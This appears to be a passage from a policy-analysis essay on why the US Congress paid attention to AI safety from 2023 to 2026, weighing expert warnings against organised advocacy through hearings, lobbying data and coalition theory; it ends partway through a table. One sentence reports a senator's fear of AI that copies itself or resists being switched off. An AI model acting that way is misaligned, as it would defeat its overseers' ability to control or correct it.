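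Coalition beliefs that take a decade to change can't explain the sevenfold rise in witnesses at AI hearings between 2022 and 2023. The advocacy coalition framework also allows for shocks, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious candidate, but that would make the shock, rather than the coalitions, the explanation for the rise.

The advocacy coalition framework better explains what happened in 2025. The party in the White House changed, and federal policy reversed. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. But attention to AI remained high, with the number of witnesses that year only about a fifth below its 2023 level. We would expect this if changes in formal authority affect policy more than they affect attention. Attention to AI safety in particular may have fallen further.

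The record is also short. The House and Senate AI caucuses date from 2017 and 2019, but serious attention to AI safety began only in 2023, so ten years of data on that attention will not be available until 2033.

The framework still helps explain how people respond to a burst of attention. Existing coalitions can supply witnesses and competing interpretations of the same event within days. For example, a safety group might treat an AI-assisted cyberattack as proof that companies need supervision, while an opponent might argue that it shows America needs better AI for defence.

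### Experts as coalition members

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith developed the framework partly to understand the role of technical information in policy. They placed researchers among the central participants and assumed that coalitions mostly use information to win arguments. If they were right, experts are part of the coalitions, so expert warning and organised advocacy are not separate explanations of what drives Congress.

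Hearings on AI give some support to this view. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach found that participants in the Senate's 2023–24 oversight hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Many had both technical expertise and an employer with an interest in the outcome, and counting them only as "expert" witnesses would hide that interest.

The distinction between experts and coalitions is still partly valid. A computer scientist who publishes a warning and later accepts a committee's invitation to testify has shared a belief without coordinating with anyone. A scientist who lets an advocacy group arrange the meetings, rehearses the testimony with its staff and endorses its bill has joined a coalition. Researchers could compare how often Congress responds in each case.

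Comparing expert warning with organised advocacy only works if the definition of a coalition is strict enough to leave some experts out. Weak coordination includes noticing what allies do and adjusting to it, so a determined researcher could place almost any outspoken scientist in a coalition. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework is largely descriptive and that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial. That seems too harsh on the claim that beliefs predict coordination, which Weible's study of fishers could have contradicted. But it is a fair criticism of any claim that experts always belong to coalitions, if no evidence could show otherwise.

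Joining a coalition may also reduce experts' influence. If members of Congress trust academics because they seem not to take sides, a scientist who becomes an advocate gets more meetings but is trusted less in them. Evidence from state legislatures is relevant here.

### Two coalitions under Biden

Maya Müller-Perron and a co-author applied the framework to AI policy during the Biden administration, in work presented at a conference in Bologna in August 2025. They identified two coalitions, the "innovation regulationists", who had a libertarian outlook and wanted minimal regulation, and the "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. They classified each coalition's beliefs, resources and strategies, and concluded that the innovation regulationists had steered policy towards limited regulation.

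Their account fits the outcome, since Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in those years. But most bills fail anyway, so we could credit the innovation regulationists with the result only if we knew that some of the bills would have passed without their opposition.

Two coalitions are also too few for studying AI safety. A group worried about discriminatory hiring software and a group worried about human extinction can both want stricter controls but hold different policy core beliefs about which problem is serious. They might compete for the same hearing slot.

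### How AI became partisan in the states

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked how a new issue becomes partisan. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They also followed four legislative debates between 2019 and 2022 through committee testimony, speeches and votes. From these they identified four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can divide legislators by party.

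Competing definitions of the problem are one trigger. In 2019 a Republican in Idaho proposed regulating the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some legislators objected. The sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how it worked, dropped a requirement to prove it free of bias, and won a unanimous vote.

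The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

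Who takes part in a debate can also make it more partisan. In 2021 insurers opposed a Colorado bill on the use of AI in insurance, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organisations supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later six academics supported a Colorado bill to limit facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes. This matches the survey, in which legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the groups to consult on ethical and social questions about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

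The last trigger is the subsystem to which legislators attach the issue. The Colorado bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, which made the debate less like the usual partisan argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this strategy subsystem shopping. It goes further than venue shopping because it presents the issue as part of a different policy area. An advocate in Washington who presents loss of control over AI as a matter of national security uses the same strategy, and gains access to the annual defence bill.

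The study is weak evidence that academics can help new rules win votes from both parties. The two Colorado bills differed in much more than their witnesses. One regulated an established industry with ten trade associations to defend it, while the other regulated schools and the police, and its main corporate opponent had little lobbying experience. The study also includes only laws that passed, and all four debates took place in state legislatures before ChatGPT existed.

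Expertise and organised advocacy were also hard to separate in Idaho. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill and testified for it. He argued for letting academics examine the software. His members also had a commercial reason to want limits on the software, since courts that rely on risk scores may release more defendants without bail.

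### Is AI policy too new for coalitions?

The framework's main predictions are about mature subsystems, in which people have argued with each other for years. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, identify three marks of a "nascent" subsystem: the issue or the way people understand it is new, government has produced little or no policy on it, and nobody is sure which level of government should handle it.

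AI safety is new to Congress, there is almost no federal law on it, and the central dispute is over who should regulate it. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and the White House published a draft national framework in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* describes a split within the parties, with many federal lawmakers wanting federal law to override state laws (preemption) while many state lawmakers want to keep their own powers.

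Ingold and colleagues studied fracking, food waste and resistance to antibiotics as new issues in Switzerland. They asked organisations about their general priorities and preferred measures, grouped them separately by each, and found that the two groupings mostly didn't match. On fracking, six of the 22 organisations were grouped apart from the rest by general priorities and four by measures, with no overlap between the six and the four.

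They also asked each organisation which others it coordinated closely with, and calculated what share of the possible links existed. When organisations working on antibiotic resistance were grouped by the measures they preferred, members of the larger group reported 16 per cent of the possible links among themselves. Members of the smaller group reported 24 per cent of the possible links to the larger group. So organisations sometimes coordinated more with a group that disagreed with them than that group's members did with each other. If AI policy resembles these cases, we can't infer a coalition from a shared opinion.

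A new subsystem can mature quickly in an emergency. In *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Garic and Leifeld (2025) analysed newspaper statements about COVID-19 policy in Britain in March and autumn 2020 and described three stages. In discovery, most organisations formed one large network looking for solutions, while a few groups defended particular industries. In differentiation, the network split over which solutions were best. In consolidation, the parts combined with compatible interest groups into two opposing coalitions.

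AI safety in Congress seems to be somewhere in the second stage. In 2023 members of both parties invited company heads and scientists to explain the technology. By 2026 distinct camps with money and staff had formed, and some had begun to combine. But the analogy is loose, because Garic and Leifeld built their model from a single case and measured who agreed with whom in the press, not who worked together.

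### The camps of 2025 and 2026

Seven camps are active on AI in Washington, and they disagree about what the main problem is. The table gives a typical policy core belief for each, though members' beliefs vary.

| Camp | What its members mostly believe | Does it meet the definition of a coalition on AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and developers need outside supervision | Probably |
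| Industry and accelerationists | Slowing American AI is the greater danger, and states should not set the rules | Probably, with divisions among companies |
| Child-safety groups | AI products harm children, and companies should be responsible | Not yet |
| Civil-rights and ethics groups | Discrimination, surveillance and corporate power are the most urgent problems | No, but probably in their own policy area |
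| Labour | Workers should have a say in how employers use AI | No, but clearly in labour policy |
| Populist conservatives | Technology companies threaten families, workers and the states | Not yet |
| China hawks | The United States must stay ahead of China and deny it advanced technology | No |

The safety groups clearly agree that the problem is serious, and there is evidence that they act together. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and two other groups coordinated strongly on a central issue by jointly sponsoring California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed. The safety groups disagree about how far to go, from reporting rules to a halt in development, but groups that agree on the problem can remain allies while favouring different policies.

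Industry has the most visible organisation. Company lobbyists work alongside accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. In 2026 The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, reported that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned meetings with legislators and a "digital army of activists" to call and email them. The group's stated aim was a national framework adopted in partnership with the administration and AI companies. Accelerationists also have allies in government. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes the December 2025 executive order as a victory for them over objections from the populist right.

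Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith defined coalitions by shared beliefs, so a group of companies protecting their profits is an awkward fit. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) addresses this by adding "material beliefs", meaning beliefs about one's own interests, which makes it easier to count industry as a coalition. But companies' interests also divide them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency about catastrophic risk, while other developers opposed state rules of that kind. A company that markets itself on safety may do better under regulation than one that doesn't.

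Child-safety groups and populist conservatives have begun to organise together. Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of conservative groups and advocates of stronger protection for children online, started in March 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). It planned to spend on polling and public relations. Its members are coordinating in the full sense, but have done so for less than a year, and concern about children doesn't commit anyone to a view on loss of control. Conservatives were also still divided. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* that several groups on the Right were competing for the president's attention, and Steve Bannon, the president's former chief strategist, told her that the fight was "by far the most brutal" in the capital.

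Civil-rights groups and unions have worked together for decades in their own areas. Unions coordinate through federations such as the AFL-CIO, and the twelve organisations that supported the Colorado insurance bill came from established civil-rights and consumer movements. For them, AI is a new subject within an older dispute. They also analyse power differently from many safety groups. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects to a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation" and focuses mainly on who controls AI and who benefits from it. Safety groups can agree with all of that and still think the most important question is whether anyone will be able to control AI at all.

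China hawks are the hardest group to assign to a coalition, because rivalry with China can justify either fewer rules for American developers, as accelerationists argue, or tighter controls on chip exports. Hawks can therefore work with industry on one bill and with safety groups on the next. Rivalry with China works better as a frame, a way of presenting an issue, than as the shared belief of a coalition on AI safety.

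Several camps were on the same side in 2025 and 2026 because they all opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. Ingold and colleagues call such alliances "coalitions of convenience" and expect them in new subsystems. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI regulation shows how wide an alliance against one proposal can be, but 99 senators don't share a policy core. If Congress settles preemption, child-safety groups, unions and populists may lose their main reason to cooperate with AI safety groups. A survey like Weible's that asked each organisation every few years whom it coordinates with would show whether the ties survive.

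## Expert warning and who gets heard

The simplest explanation of congressional attention to AI safety is that expert warning is enough to produce it. This explanation has four premises: experts notice the danger before other people do, legislators hear them, legislators believe them, and Congress then gives the issue time without pressure from organised groups. A warning can fail at any of these points. A scientist can be right and never get a meeting, or convince a senator who then does nothing.

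Only the last premise conflicts with the explanation that organised advocacy drives congressional attention. Advocates can accept that scientists saw the danger first, since their own case depends on it.

### Whether experts notice first

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, described a decade of research on how people could keep control over machines more powerful than themselves. Congress showed little interest for most of that decade, and few witnesses testified about AI on any subject. So at least some experts noticed the problem early, but that wasn't enough to get Congress's attention.

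Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, suggests why academics in particular might take up an issue early. Universities reward original work, so a professor loses little by studying a problem that no politician cares about. Think tanks have to show donors that policymakers use their research, and federal agencies need Congress to protect their budgets, so both tend to wait until an issue is on the agenda. If Dye is right, academics should make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is new and a smaller share once other organisations start working on it.

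Dye tested this on about 61,000 congressional hearings held between 1969 and 2021. Dye counted as academics only researchers at the most research-intensive American universities, excluding presidents, deans and other administrators. Academics appeared at 21 per cent of hearings and made up 18 per cent of the witnesses at those hearings. Dye measured how new a hearing's subject was by comparing a summary of the hearing, in three ways, with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic, such as energy or defence.

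| Measure | How Dye calculated it | Associated change in academics' share of witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| New words | Number of words that no earlier summary on the topic had used | Up about 1 percentage point for each new word |
| Distance in meaning | A language model turns each summary into a list of numbers, which Dye compares with the average for the previous five Congresses (0 means the same meaning, 1 means unrelated) | Up about 6 points between a fairly familiar hearing (0.30) and a fairly unusual one (0.62) |
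| Familiar words | Average number of times earlier summaries had used the same words, on a logarithmic scale | Down about 1 point for each step up the scale, which is roughly 2.7 times as many uses |

The measure of meaning helps avoid mistaking a new name for a new problem. For example, a hearing on "climate change" would contain new words even if the committee had already held several on "global warming".

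By contrast, think tanks, federal agencies and Congress's own analytical agencies mostly made up a smaller share of the witnesses on new subjects, so committees were not just inviting more experts of every kind. Having a Democrat as committee chair made no clear difference.

The six-point figure is probably too high for a typical committee, because Dye's plotted predictions are for the House Science Committee, which often hears from academics. Across all hearings, academics average a little under 4 per cent of witnesses. Dye's coefficient implies that the same change in novelty would raise that to between 5 and 6 per cent. This is a large proportional increase, but most panels on new subjects would probably still have no academic.

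Dye also studied only hearings that took place, so professors whose warnings never led to one don't appear in the data. The results show whom committees turn to once they have decided to look at something unfamiliar, but not whether academics persuaded them to look. The comparison leaves out companies too, which matters a great deal for AI because companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems.

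### Which experts committees invite

Committee staff look for possible witnesses and the chair makes the final choice, although the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Places have become harder to get. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and found that about a fifth as many people now testify as in the late 1970s. Over the whole period, executive-branch officials made up 25 per cent of witnesses, corporations 9 per cent, and universities and think tanks together 8 per cent.

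Ban and colleagues then compared House hearings that considered a specific bill with hearings that didn't. Committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporate witnesses when there was no bill, and relatively more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups when there was one. Their explanation is that a chair who hasn't yet taken a position wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it.

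If AI safety follows this pattern, scientists are most likely to testify at hearings held before there is legislation, and organised groups have a better chance afterwards. Expert warning and organised advocacy would then explain congressional attention at different stages. But companies are also more likely to appear at the exploratory stage, so the pattern gives scientists no advantage over them.

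Party politics also affects who testifies. When one party held the House and the other the presidency, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks rose by two percentage points, about a fifth above its average, while the share of officials fell. Chairs apparently preferred outside researchers to officials from the other party's administration. An election can therefore improve a scientist's chance of testifying even if the science hasn't changed.

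Researchers who testify do seem to offer more analysis than many other witnesses. Ban and colleagues searched House testimony from 1997 to 2016 for words associated with analysis. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,900. This is a crude measure, since a witness can use analytical words and be wrong.

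Expertise independent of business is harder to find in AI. When legislators lack technical knowledge, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Many of the people best able to correct those briefings work for the same companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him saying their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given no other direction. Staff in that position have little basis for choosing between experts who disagree.

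Leach, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counts ten industry representatives among the sixteen participants in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Leach's own list of witnesses, however, has 21 names. Eight have only a technology-industry label, seven have an academic one, and the rest include media executives, a state official and a former OpenAI employee. Industry was the largest group on that list, but it was a majority only if we add the academics and researchers who had also worked in the industry.

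A third of the witnesses were academics, far above the average in Dye's data, as we would expect for a new subject. Dye would have counted fewer of them, since he included only those at American universities and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, works in Montreal. The two studies don't contradict each other, because academics can make up an unusually large share of witnesses even when industry is the largest group.

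Leach focuses more on what senators came to believe than on who testified. Industry witnesses repeatedly presented AI as hugely beneficial, impossible to stop and essential to American values, and senators echoed these ideas without the qualifications. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. Two months later Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

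Some of this influence may not have come from industry. Russell, an academic, told the senators that AI able to match people at everything could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach also set out to find ideas that serve industry, so finding them is unsurprising. The study is good evidence that senators shared these ideas with company witnesses, but weaker evidence that they learned them from those witnesses.

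### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it (Fortune, 2023). In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the methods behind current AI, left Google and began warning about the technology in interviews.

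On 16 May Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the first hearing. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, records Blumenthal making a similar point about the public's months of fascination with ChatGPT. Both senators attributed the timing to a popular product. Neither opened by saying that scientists had alarmed him, though Durbin, who chaired the full committee, mentioned experts who had told him that AI was a different kind of technology.

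Blumenthal also quoted one of Altman's warnings accurately but took it to be about jobs. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

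On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The next hearing on rules for AI, on 25 July, went much further into AI safety. The witnesses were Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal talked about AI that copies itself, creates viruses or resists attempts to turn it off. He said the witnesses' testimony reinforced these fears and that many other experts had also mentioned extinction. He now wanted a new agency that would develop countermeasures as well as write rules.

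The statement can't have caused the series of hearings, because Blumenthal had already announced on 16 May that he and Hawley would hold more. It may have helped change their focus, but so may the choice of witnesses, the replies in May and Blumenthal's conversations in Connecticut, where, he said, people kept calling AI "scary".

Blumenthal accepted the experts' proposals for licensing and independent testing, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush. The first AI bill that he and Hawley introduced after the May hearing would have let people sue AI companies for harm by denying the companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms. The senators credited witnesses with that idea, but it had little to do with extinction.

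The stronger warnings also drew a smaller audience. The official records list 13 senators at the May hearing and five in July. Blumenthal said many members were travelling on the day of the July hearing, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of interest. Still, Altman's celebrity may have attracted more senators than two of the world's leading AI researchers could.

From September to December, Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the press and the public. More than 60 senators came to the first, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, union leaders and civil-rights advocates. Hawley stayed away and criticised the senators for taking advice from the largest technology companies. One of the last forums was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", so extinction risk was now part of the Senate leadership's programme.

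AI safety was the subject of one of the nine Senate forums. The plan the four senators published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research, and left most questions about catastrophic risk to committees. The forums show that expert warnings could get AI safety discussed at the highest level of the Senate, but not that the warnings changed the Senate's priorities.

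### Company heads and open letters

Altman and Amodei warned about technology their own companies were building. Durbin said he couldn't recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation. One reading is that such warnings are more credible because company heads have a commercial reason to say their products are safe.

But a company can also have a commercial interest in regulation. Altman suggested licences for models above a certain level of capability, and OpenAI could have afforded the cost of getting one more easily than a new competitor could. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. And a company that asks for rules early may get to help write them. These incentives make it hard to tell from the request whether Altman was sincere, though they don't show that he was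 insincere.

Amodei is harder to classify because he was a researcher before he ran a company. He told senators that Anthropic and biosecurity specialists had spent six months studying how AI could help people misuse biology. Outsiders would have struggled to do that study because the company controls the model. Refusing to count interested parties as experts would therefore exclude some of the best evidence. Blumenthal introduced Amodei, Bengio and Russell together as "three true experts".

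The number of independent experts at the May and July hearings depends on how the six witnesses are classified. If we go by main employer, there were three, Marcus, Bengio and Russell. If we go by Blumenthal's description and add Amodei, there were four. If any link to the industry disqualifies a witness, only Russell is left, because Marcus had founded AI companies and Leach labels Bengio as both industry and academic. A researcher could therefore use the same two hearings to argue either that experts had the senators' attention or that companies did.

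Asking what someone stands to lose by giving a warning would be more informative. Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, which would bind Anthropic too. We could give his warning more weight if Anthropic still supported the tests after a bill specified them and a competitor offered to accept weaker ones.

Open letters raise a similar problem, because scientists and organisations jointly produced the two best-known warnings of 2023. Scientists lent their reputations, while organisations with staff wrote or circulated the text, collected signatures and dealt with reporters. Few people would have noticed the warnings without the scientists' names. The scientists would presumably have held the same views without the organisations' help, but they might have expressed them separately, at different times and in different words.

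When Blumenthal rejected a pause, he attributed the idea to "some of the experts" and didn't mention the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for one. If legislators remember the signatories but not the organiser, anyone who studies speeches and transcripts will overestimate what experts achieve on their own.

The institute also submitted a memorandum for the May hearing. On the day of the July hearing, Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, praised the committee on the institute's behalf for consulting leading experts and urged Congress to regulate. Other groups and companies sent material too, including a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, that takes up more than 1,200 pages of the printed record for May. It seems unlikely that many senators read the report, so the presence of organised groups at a hearing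 is poor evidence that they had any effect.

Hinton's is the closest example of an expert warning without an organisation behind it. He resigned, spoke to reporters and got worldwide coverage. That suggests a famous enough scientist can reach the public alone, but very few scientists are that famous, and Hinton's warnings came in the same weeks as the letters and the first hearing. The resignations of 2026 are similar cases.

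### What happened when 7,300 offices got an email

The field experiment on state legislators that Daniel Schiff described in 2022 provides better-controlled evidence. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, as they report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They randomly assigned each office to receive one of six messages, which contained either a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, basic background on the think tank. Each of these three types came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

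One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, registered for a webinar about AI or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, or 30 per cent in Schiff and Schiff's later summary for the London School of Economics. On either figure, offices were about as likely to respond to a story about one man's arrest as to a set of facts. The ethical and economic versions of the messages also did equally well with legislators of both parties. Offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI.

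These are relative increases. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 offices had responded to the control email. A 28 per cent increase would mean 64 responses, so expert information would have led 14 more offices to respond, while 936 still would not have.

Random assignment means that the content of the emails caused the difference in clicks. A click is a form of attention, since somebody in the office, quite possibly an aide, was curious enough to open a link, but it doesn't show that the legislator saw the material, believed it or remembered it a week later. The experiment also studied state legislatures before ChatGPT, when AI was less familiar and fewer people were competing to explain it.

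The experiment shows that expert content improves an organisation's outreach, but it can't show whether experts succeed without organised help, because a think tank sent every email, including the control. To compare experts with organisations, researchers would need to send some offices a message from a scientist writing alone and others the same message from an organisation. The expert information also explained AI in general terms, so it was closer to a briefing than to a warning of catastrophe.

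### Congress without its own experts

Legislators depend on outsiders partly because they abolished their own source of advice. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that studied new technologies at the request of committees. Its staff also helped committees find scientists and make sense of conflicting expert opinions. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called the office very useful and none called it useless, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. Republicans won control of the House in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

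Ban and colleagues found that the House committees that had relied on the office most invited relatively fewer outside experts after losing it, rather than inviting more to make up for the loss. They compared these two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the other committees before and after 1995. Witnesses from universities and think tanks had averaged about 7 per cent of the total before the change, and their share in the two committees then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the others. The drop lasted through the following two Congresses.

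Finding a good scientific witness takes knowledge, and the people who had it were gone. But the House also cut committee staff in 1995, so Ban and colleagues can't attribute the whole fall to the closure. The affected group had only two committees, so something else particular to those two could also explain part of the fall.

The loss of in-house analysts affects the second and third premises of the expert-warning explanation. A committee with its own analysts can look for a danger before anyone lobbies it, and can check an alarming claim with a source that has no stake in the matter. Without them, scientific warnings reach committees mainly through those with the means to deliver them, such as companies, think tanks, advocacy groups and the privately funded fellows who work in congressional offices. This gives organised groups influence over which experts Congress hears, even when the experts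 are honest and independent.

The office did not guarantee that Congress would act in time, though. In 1993 it warned in a report that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. It took an attack to make Congress look for the report. Legislators cited it at a hearing in November 2001, six years after the office shut down, when letters containing anthrax had already killed people and closed a Senate office building.

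Congress still gets technical analysis from the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, but members have tried repeatedly since 2019 to revive the old office. On 29 October 2026 five House members, including Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the summer's draft on AI, introduced the latest bill. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that any member could ask the new office for help and that the office would have to respond within 14 days. Formal assessments would need approval from a bipartisan board of members from both chambers.

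If the bill to revive Congress's tech expertise office passed, a member who received an alarming letter from AI researchers could ask government scientists about it before meeting the group that organised it. But the bill had about two months to pass before the end of the Congress, and similar bills had failed in earlier ones. It specifies no money for the office, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, although the most recent request was for only $6 million.

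## Organised advocacy for AI safety on Capitol Hill

Some people think organised advocacy drives congressional attention to AI safety. They argue that warnings about new technology are plentiful and Congress has little time, so most warnings come to nothing. On this view, the ones that reach the agenda are those that organised groups take to members' offices.

There have been many warnings about AI since 2023, but competition for Congress's time has also grown. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues at some point in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. That number had risen by nearly 170 per cent in three years, and the vast majority represented companies. But the amount of attention Congress gives AI is not fixed, as the surge in witnesses in 2023 showed, so AI safety may compete less with farming or defence than with other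 worries about AI, such as jobs and electricity bills.

It is harder to check whether organised groups carried the warnings that got Congress's attention. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was registered to lobby only from 11 September that year. The Senate hearings took place in May and July, so the fund's registered lobbying can't have prompted the first burst of attention. Other kinds of organisation might have, because donors had been funding research on AI risk at Washington think tanks since 2019.

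Even if groups carried nearly all the successful warnings, congressional attention might not depend on them. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and organised groups take up 90 of them. If ten warnings lead to hearings, nine of them backed by groups, the success rate is one in ten with or without a group. Showing that advocacy drives attention requires evidence that warnings taken up by groups succeed more often than similar warnings that are not.

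### What lobbyists give a legislator

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that legislators have more goals than their staff have time to pursue. Lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labour, so those allies can do more of what they already wanted to do. This offers a reason why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Earlier theories, which treated lobbying either as a trade of donations for votes or as persuasion, did not explain this very well.

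Suppose an office has 40 hours of staff time a week, and its member cares equally about AI safety and farm policy, so each gets 20 hours. An advocacy group then does 20 hours of useful work on AI safety, such as writing briefing notes and looking for cosponsors. The office now has 60 hours of work to divide, and the member still wants an even split. AI safety gets 30 hours, 20 from the group and 10 from the staff, who spend their other 30 hours on farm policy. Work on AI safety has risen by half although the member's priorities haven't changed, and half of the group's effort has in effect gone to farm policy. If the member cared nothing about AI safety, the staff would have no use for the group's help.

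On this theory, advocates get more activity out of concerned members and very little out of indifferent ones. Something else has to make members concerned, and expert warnings may be what does so. If they are, experts and advocates would each do a job that the other can't do well, as in the invented example of four Congresses.

Former congressional staff are good at getting offices to talk to advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. It named two lobbyists, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed that April lists six lobbyists working on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. All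 six had worked in Congress. One, Chris Stewart, had been a Republican congressman for ten years, and another had been deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal. Four came from Republican offices and two from Democratic ones, so the team had contacts in both parties.

Once advocacy groups have access, they can bring experts with them. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, organised an exhibition in a House office building where research teams demonstrated new AI systems, according to its *Leading Research Institutions Showcase Real-Time AI Threats*.

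Groups also write legislative text, which saves congressional offices work. The Center for AI Policy drafted a model bill that would require independent auditors to evaluate advanced systems before companies got a licence. Think tank researchers do similar work. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a policy network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, as Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott stressed that it wasn't a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because he hadn't finished it. By September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a framework that included licences for advanced AI. But Sam Altman had proposed licences in an open hearing in May,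 so the timing doesn't show whether Alstott's draft influenced the framework.

Groups can also get voters to write to their representatives. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, reports that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in the United States. If all of them had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 365 on average.

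### The safety groups and their resources

The table covers six groups that have pressed Congress on AI safety since 2023. The lobbying total for Americans for Responsible Innovation comes from Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, and the total for Encode comes from Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. ControlAI's staffing comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment by two members of an allied group.

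| Group | Scale of its work | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An open letter and a memorandum to the Senate in 2023, then events on Capitol Hill | A pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems; limits on the open release of models |
| Center for AI Policy | 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, by its own count; closed in 2025 | Licences and independent audits; later, narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety planning |
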